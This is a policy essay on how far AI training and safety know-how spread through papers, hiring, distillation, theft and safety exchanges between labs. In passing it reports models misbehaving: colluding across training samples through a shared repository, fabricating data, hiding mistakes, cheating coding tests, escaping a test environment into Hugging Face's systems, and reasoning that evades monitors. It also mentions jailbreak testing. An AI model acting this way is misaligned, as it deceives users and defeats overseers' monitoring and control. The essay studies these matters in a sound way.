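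Other groups had already produced several reproductions by April 2025, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025). TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, looked for the R1-Zero effect at low cost. SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tried the method on small models. Open-R1, from Hugging Face, set out to rebuild the whole process and had to assemble its own training data, including the math problem set OpenR1-Math-220k.

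The full recipe was harder to reproduce. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a May 2025 survey of these projects, found that many details needed to match R1's performance were still undisclosed, and that nobody had settled the best design for the learning algorithm or the rewards. So the R1 paper was enough for skilled readers to reproduce the basic effect on a small scale within three months, but they still had to work out much of the full recipe themselves.

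DeepSeek later showed that it could have written down more. A revised version of the paper lists settings such as the learning rate, the number of questions in each step and the point at which the team doubled the maximum length of an answer, after which performance jumped. It also explains in two sentences what goes wrong when one setting, the "clip ratio", is too low or too high, which is causal knowledge that a settings file leaves out. The clip ratio limits how far a single update can push the model. If it is too low, the model doesn't learn from many of the tokens it should, and if it is too high, training may become unstable.

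### What a secret is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known argument that a few such sentences can be very valuable. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, argued that someone could pass on many key algorithmic secrets in a short conversation, and that American labs protected them about as well as an ordinary start-up protects its software. He argued that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

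The estimate rests on a trend. Aschenbrenner took algorithms to improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, which means that the same computing power goes about 3.2 times as far each year. A lead of t years is then worth a factor of 10^(0.5t) in computing power:

| Lead in algorithms | Equivalent advantage in computing power |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 7 months | 2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
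| 4 years | 100 times |

A secret worth ten times the computing power therefore has to save a rival about two years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner expected secrets to be worth that much. He thought open models were good in 2024 because the labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years before. He expected the leading American labs to pull far ahead once publication stopped, unless their secrets leaked.

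More than two years after Aschenbrenner's forecast, the leaders are months ahead, not years. That counts against the forecast only if the labs kept their secrets, and public lag figures can't show whether they did. The R1 case supports a weaker version of the claim. The idea of rewarding correct final answers and letting the model find its own way of reasoning fits in one sentence, and it mattered a great deal. But it was useful to DeepSeek because the company already had the base model, the algorithm and the staff.

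Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, while a larger number need the basic idea. An overheard conversation is more likely to give away the idea than the details.

Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put a much smaller value on inside knowledge. He guessed that a job at a frontier AI company, with all the private information that comes with it, would be as useful as a crystal ball that showed him what he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he did not run a proper survey.

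The two estimates measure different things. Shlegeris asked how much the information would help him make AI go well, not how much it would help someone train a model. A trick that halved the cost of a training run could be worth a lot of money to a competitor but be no help to a safety researcher trying to work out whether the finished model will deceive people. He ranked algorithms and architecture as the least important kind of inside information for his purposes, behind safety work and early knowledge of what models can do.

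The figure is also lower because he talks to lab employees all the time, and some of them occasionally tell him what seem to be important proprietary secrets. Someone without those contacts would gain more from a job inside a lab. An average of 2.5 months can also hide rare cases that matter much more, such as the ten months of secrecy before o1.

Shlegeris and Aschenbrenner do disagree on one point, whether the companies have much "secret sauce". Shlegeris doubts it because open-weight models stay close behind with less computing power and worse data. But he adds in a footnote that their developers probably trained them partly on the outputs of other models, so the small gap in capability hides a larger gap in algorithms. If he is right, the small capability gap is poor evidence that the companies have little secret sauce.

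### How the craft gets out

Open-weight developers publish a lot, but not everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Data choices are among the parts of the craft that depend most on judgment, so someone who reads everything these labs release still misses an important part of it.

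Labs can also discover things independently. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI and Anthropic both knew about the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws show how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. A lab could therefore reveal a secret method because it thinks everybody already has it.

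In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner said algorithmic secrets frequently move between companies and countries when researchers change employers. Toner directs a Georgetown University research centre and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Like Aschenbrenner, she said such a secret is often only a few sentences long. A new recruit can supply those sentences and also help when the method fails on the new employer's model.

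An employee can pass on a lab's know-how before leaving. In xAI v. OpenAI, a trade secret case that produced rulings in 2026, part of the dispute was about a presentation an engineer gave during recruitment. Job candidates have to describe their past work to show their skill, and a slide may be enough to explain what worked. A court has to decide whether such a presentation disclosed a trade secret and who is responsible, but not whether the audience could have used what they heard to train a better model.

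In distillation, a lab sends large numbers of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers, which requires no contact with the competitor's staff. Toner relayed a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model Raschka's three-month figure is based on, so some of that closeness may come from distillation.

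Toner stressed that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It supplies training data and lets a follower speed up or skip some stages. Public information does not show how much it has helped Chinese labs. Distillation also involves a delay, because a follower can't query a model until it has access. A lab that relied on distillation could stay a few months behind for years and never learn how its rival chose the data or rescued a failing run.

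Thefts from AI companies have involved very different kinds of information. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. The OpenAI messages come closest to training craft. Toner did not link any of the thefts to an improvement in a particular rival's model.

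### Why short lags do not show that the craft is easy to write down

A follower that is four months behind could have reached that position by any of these routes, or several at once, and most of them do not depend on documents.

| Route | What reaches the rival | What a short lag by this route would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Papers, code and sometimes weights | Skilled readers can learn much of the craft from text, or can build on the weights without learning it |
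| Independent discovery | At most, the news that something works | Good labs can develop the craft themselves |
| Hiring | People and what they remember | The craft moves with people, whether or not anyone has written it down |
| Distillation | A model's answers | A rival can match some results without the craft |
| Theft | Messages, code, data or weights | It depends on what the thief took |

Only publication and some kinds of theft test whether text can convey training craft. Even in these cases, success depends partly on the reader's own skill, as it did for the groups that reproduced R1 on a small scale.

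Long lags would be equally hard to interpret. If Chinese labs fell two years behind, a shortage of chips could explain the gap even if unwritten craft played no part. The observed lags make it unlikely that tacit know-how alone can keep every well-equipped rival behind for years. They are consistent with a craft that is mostly written down, or with one that is mostly unwritten but that several labs have learned separately.

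A more useful comparison would have two teams with similar experience and the same number of chips try to reproduce a new technique, one with the full recipe and the other knowing only that it works. The difference in their times would show how much time the recipe saved. The R1 case slightly resembles this comparison, because DeepSeek had to work from an announcement, while the groups that followed it had a detailed paper. But DeepSeek was trying to match the best model in the world and TinyZero was trying to get a small model to show the same effect cheaply, so their times can't be compared.

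## What written safety exchanges give away and what they teach

Nobody has run that kind of comparison with safety documents either. But AI labs have published or exchanged enough of them to show what a rival would read and how much of it would help the rival build a better model.

### The exchanges that exist

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, operates the most formal channel between labs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. Six companies are taking part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

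- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning the people who try to steal or manipulate a model and the methods they use
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

None of these categories requires a lab to explain how it trained a model. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as designing tests or generating artificial training data to fix a known weakness. This rule can keep a rival's data out of a product, but engineers can still remember which approach failed.

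Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe those improvements, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies learned.

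In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, which any paying developer can use to send questions to a model. According to OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025), both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI didn't need Claude's weights or an account of how Anthropic had trained it. Labs also publish system cards with their major models, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added.

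The newest promises are vaguer. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which the press calls the Paris Call. The signatories commit to sharing information in general, but on serious incidents they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They make firmer commitments on tests, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

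More direct cooperation may follow. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two senators had proposed a narrow exemption covering information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The three labs also plan a joint standards body that would work without government oversight and might start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

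### Incident notices

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which models used the company's internal software repository to exchange requests and answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate. In another, a model searched public code for exposed API keys (passwords that let one program use another), failed to get the information it was looking for, and made up earnings data.

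Another lab could act on the message-board case the same day by checking whether its own models can write to any shared storage during training. The notice can be short because every lab already knows how to restrict access and needs only a reason to check shared storage. Without the notice, a lab might find the problem only after its own models had exploited it.

A competitor would learn much less about how to build a model. It might guess that OpenAI trains models on financial work, and it would learn that an unreleased model in the Astra family existed. It would probably have heard both within months anyway.

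OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer. The manufacturers Mansfield studied typically kept the details of a new product from rivals for about a year, but a lab loses little by describing a fault within days, because the description doesn't contain a product that rivals could copy.

Speed also depends on noticing the problem. The oldest of the six cases dated from October, 11 months before the announcement. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, so the company may have discovered the early cases late.

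If nobody has worked out why an incident happened, a notice can describe only the behaviour, and other labs have to investigate for themselves instead of copying a fix. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations or spread the lessons across the industry. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

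### Evaluation results

In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more answers. A salesperson at either company could use these results, but they don't show how to train a model that answers more questions correctly. The models were already on sale, so any customer with some skill in testing could have found much the same in a few weeks. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published the results, so much of what rivals learned about OpenAI concerned older models.

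The labs seem to have learned something, though much of it confirmed what they already knew. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both found reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI says the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic's choice of test situations was less familiar and included whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and conversations about spirituality. A lab that already knows how to build tests can get an idea for a new one from a heading alone.

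System cards describe newer models, so they can reveal more. OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less effective than monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also said that a new technique called recurrent depth had little or nothing to do with this, which the essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts. In published research, recurrent depth means running text through the same layers of a network several times, which lets a model do more work without writing more words.

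A competitor reading about Astra would learn that a leading lab considered repeating layers worth using in a flagship model, but not how many times OpenAI repeats them or how it keeps training stable. Papers on the idea were already public, so learning that OpenAI uses it might be the most valuable part, much as the o1 announcement was useful without describing the algorithm.

Safety researchers need the same detail, because people who monitor a model's written reasoning may miss something if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. OpenAI could have left recurrent depth out of its discussion of monitoring, but then readers could not have considered it as a possible cause.

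### Evaluation methods

Other labs can download Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which AI agents create test situations for another model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presents it as a way to speed up safety research. As with Matsushita's bread machine, users get a result without acquiring its builders' skill. Petri examines a model's behaviour from outside, so Anthropic can release it without explaining how it trains Claude.

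A rival can still use a good safety test for training by rewarding a model for passing it, much as DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct answers. The exchange has served its purpose if the model then behaves better. But if the model only learns to recognise the test, passing no longer means much, and the lab that wrote the test may also lose a useful tool.

A finished test can leave out much of the skill that went into making it. For one test, OpenAI used conversations in which human red-teamers had led particular OpenAI models to disobey a system message, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. OpenAI replayed these conversations to the Claude models, which did slightly better than o3. It warned that the comparison wasn't fair, because Claude might have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. A lab that received only the conversations could check its own model against these known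 attacks, but would still need people who could find new ones that work on that model.

Interpreting the results takes judgment too. In one set of jailbreak tests, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. A lab that ran the same test without looking at individual answers might have spent weeks fixing a weakness its model didn't have.

OpenAI found the exercise fairly straightforward to run, but it was using its own tests. A lab that adopted another lab's tests would have to learn which failures to take seriously. An experienced team would probably need months to design similar tests itself. A lab that shares a test therefore gives up little of its lead and may save the other lab a good deal of work.

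### Accounts of failures in training

Accounts of failed training could leak more than incident notices do, because a rival that knows which methods failed can avoid trying them. How much an account leaks depends on whether it describes what the model did or what the engineers did.

While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source. That description is enough for another lab to look for the same behaviour in its own models. To prevent it, the lab would want to know which tasks and rewards encouraged the deception and which changes stopped it. A competitor's product team would want the same information, because customers don't want invented data. Adding details that help with prevention therefore makes the account more like part of a training recipe.

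OpenAI has also reported that it took an internal model offline to build new safeguards because the model's problems were so severe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called this "one hell of a candid report" in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. He adds that OpenAI did not post it on its official account because it feared people would see it as hype. A weak model could not produce some of these failures, so a competitor that believes the report also learns that the lab has a very capable model.

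A rival training similar models on similar tasks would probably run into many of the same failures within a generation or two. A written account of those failures saves the rival their cost, which could be small for a post-training experiment and very large for a pretraining run.

### Safety training recipes

Some safety techniques can be described in a sentence. Models that learn to write code sometimes cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Anthropic trained a model on examples of such cheating but worded the training prompts as requests for it. The model did not learn a general habit of cheating, plausibly because it learned to cheat only on request.

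Any lab with a working post-training system could try this on a small model within days. A coding model that doesn't cheat is also easier to sell, so a competitor would have a commercial reason to copy the technique.

Other recipes take far more work to apply. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Both companies have published papers on their methods, but anyone applying them still has to write the rules, choose the examples and decide how to combine this training with the rest of the model's training.

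Participants in an Anthropic research programme, working with Thinking Machines Lab, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did different models from the same company. Some of this variation may be deliberate, since companies may want different behaviour and they revise their rules between models. But the variation within companies suggests that even a lab with all its own documents may not reproduce the same character in another model.

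A rough sum helps to compare a compact trick with a complex recipe:

expected lead lost = chance that the text is usable × months until independent discovery

The inputs below are invented, including the assumption that a rival would discover the compact trick on its own in three months and the complex recipe in ten. The last column shows the expected loss of lead over whichever of five equally capable rivals does best, if all five read the document and succeed or fail independently.

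| Document | Chance that one rival can use it | Months until independent discovery | Months lost, one reader | Months lost, five readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact trick | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Complex recipe | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

With one reader, sharing the compact trick loses the lab more lead time on average than sharing the recipe, even though the recipe would have stayed secret more than three times as long. The argument from tacitness is strongest here, because the difficulty of using the written recipe protects the lab. With five readers, sharing the recipe loses more, because the chance that at least one of them can use it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and that rival gains 10 months.

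The five-reader figure for the recipe is probably too high, because if the text omits an essential detail, all five readers may fail for the same reason. The online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that private channels between labs could lower the commercial risk of sharing sensitive safety research, and the calculation still gives this some support. The reduction may be modest, because a channel's members are also the readers best able to use a difficult document. If a Forum member had a 30% chance of using the recipe, the expected loss from sharing it with that member alone would be three months.

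The calculation also leaves out the time a rival needs to get the method working. If a reader who could use the recipe still needed four months, it would gain six months instead of ten, and the expected loss to one reader would fall to 0.6 months. The loss is even smaller if an employee who knows the recipe is likely to join the rival first.

### Feedback training, the hard case

The sum treats all months of lead as equally valuable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how wrong that can be. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core technique in 2017. They wanted a way to train a system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, which is a basic problem in AI safety. For a language model, it works like this:

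1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same question.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. It predicts the chance that a person will prefer A to B as 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).
4. Reinforcement learning then makes answers with high scores more likely.

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time, and a two-point difference raises this to about 88%. The person never has to explain the choice, so the method can capture some preferences that people could not put into words.

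RLHF also makes models much easier to use. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF to illustrate what a stolen insight could be worth. Someone who had obtained the core techniques before publication could have made every later language model more usable and better aligned, though they would not have gained a model itself.

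The 2017 RLHF paper is the clearest counterexample to the premise that safety documents contain little of competitive value. RLHF trains a model to do what people want, which makes it safer in some respects and also a better product. Nobody could have removed the commercially valuable part from the paper and still taught the safety method.

A lab reviewing the paper before publication would also have struggled to predict how much losing its lead would matter. The experiments were on video games and simulated robots, and language models were not yet good enough to make a popular chatbot. The reviewer might have estimated correctly how soon rivals could reproduce the method and still thought the lost lead was worth almost nothing.

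The know-how also spread as people changed employers. Two of the six authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, which Leike joined in 2024. Outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic owed to the paper and how much to its authors.

A lab can at least ask whether customers would pay for the behaviour that a safety method produces. Customers will pay for models that follow instructions, admit uncertainty and don't cheat on coding tests. Few will pay extra for a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, or for a better way to catch a model sabotaging its own developer. Describing methods for these last two purposes is less likely to strengthen a competitor's product, unless the description also reveals how the lab trains its models.

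### If text conveys little craft, it may teach little safety

Tacit know-how is hard to pass on in writing, which is a problem for a lab that wants others to learn from its safety work. RLHF also provides the best evidence on how well others can learn a safety method from a written description. In 2020, OpenAI published results on using RLHF to train models that summarise online posts. In 2024, Shengyi Huang and colleagues openly reproduced the way those results improved with larger models, and listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered.

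So a capable outside team could rebuild the method, but only by recovering many small details. The four-year interval is weak evidence of how hard that was, because nobody knows when a team first made a serious attempt. Once the details were public, later readers could start from them.

Outsiders know much less about character training, which shapes the personality and values a model displays. Shlegeris says very little is public about how frontier companies do it. In 2025, Sharan Maiya and colleagues published an open version that other researchers can study, but outsiders can't check how closely it resembles the companies' methods.

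Secrecy alone could explain this gap. Anthropic or OpenAI may have a complete internal description of character training that a competitor could follow, so the lack of public detail doesn't show that the skill is tacit. The methods that outsiders have rebuilt are also unusual, because their developers chose to publish them and researchers could demonstrate them on fairly small models.

Character training may still be harder to teach than RLHF, because it interacts with the rest of training. Shlegeris thinks the way companies combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capabilities could matter for judging whether a model might scheme against its developers. A document that covered only the character examples might omit whatever makes them work, but explaining how a lab combines them with the rest of training would reveal some of its most valuable know-how.

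It is unclear how much outsiders are missing. Shlegeris considers alignment training the most important subject on which company staff know much more than outsiders, yet he estimates an insider's whole advantage at only 2.5 months. Some employees he knows moderately changed their views on misalignment risk after learning how their companies train models. Others told him the private information made little difference.

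A reader who follows a safety recipe badly may also fail to notice. Scientists who built a TEA laser could see whether it worked, and engineers who follow a training recipe for mathematics can compare their model's score with the original's. But a safeguard against deception can appear to work either because the model has stopped deceiving people or because it has become better at hiding its deception. Even if safety and capability know-how were equally tacit, safety know-how would probably be harder to learn from text, because readers would get less reliable feedback on their mistakes.

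The same calculation can measure what a reader gains. If a document gives a lab a 10% chance of being able to use a safety recipe that would otherwise take it 10 months to develop, the document saves the lab one month on average. That saving may justify sharing a recipe with no commercial value, because the sender loses almost nothing, but sharing it does not guarantee that the reader can use the safeguard. Where the safety method is also the commercial method, as with RLHF, each month the reader saves is also a month of lead the sender loses.

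### Teaching more exposes more

A lab that wants another lab to master a difficult method can supplement the text by hosting some of the other lab's employees for a while or by working with that lab on the method. As in ordinary firms, a visitor could learn what the document left out, for example by asking an engineer why a test result looked suspicious.

Suppose a secondment raises the other lab's chance of being able to use the recipe from 10% to 50%. The recipe would then save that lab an average of five months instead of one. If the recipe also makes models more saleable, the host's expected loss rises from one month to five. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, and they leave out everything else the visitor might learn. The host can't review every casual conversation the way it can review a document before sending it.

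Security experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through people and procedures as highly feasible at every level of attacker skill. The resulting report treats casual conversations and conference talks as major risks. Its main principle of defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving staff only the information they need. A host could likewise confine a secondee to the safety team. But if the method depends on how the lab trains the rest of the model, the secondee would miss some of what the visit was supposed to teach.

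The lab with the method could send its engineers out instead. They would see the other lab's models and problems, and could decide what to say about their own. The lab receiving help would then bear most of the unintended exposure, which it may accept more readily because it also gets the benefit. But the learners would not see the original at work, as the laser builders had needed to.

Allowing follow-up questions is an easier way to supplement a document. The engineers who repaired the circuit-board machines von Hippel studied needed facts that were easy to send, but nobody could have predicted which ones. A lab adapting another lab's safeguard may be in the same position. A few calls after it has tried the method could supply the missing details, and the lab answering could still refuse questions about its training recipe. The lab asking can also leak information, because its questions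 show what it is building and where it is stuck.

Joint work exposes less when it doesn't involve either side's secrets. Anthropic's study with Thinking Machines Lab compared how finished models behaved, so nobody had to reveal how they had trained them. Two labs could also practise a safety method together on an open-weight model. They could watch each other work without giving access to their own systems, but would still have to find out whether the method worked on their own models.

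Evaluators inside labs are a different case because they don't sell a competing model. Shlegeris guesses that, of the things a chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, a technical employee knows more than half. An evaluator with similar access could find out whether a safeguard works in practice, which a system card might not show. Someone who had worked inside several labs could also tell one of them that its monitoring was unusually weak without naming the lab whose monitoring was better.

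Explaining how to fix the monitoring would be riskier, because the evaluator might have learned the fix from a competitor. Labs could agree in advance which methods evaluators may pass on. They would also need rules for evaluators who change jobs, since someone who has seen several labs' training from the inside would be an attractive hire for any of them.
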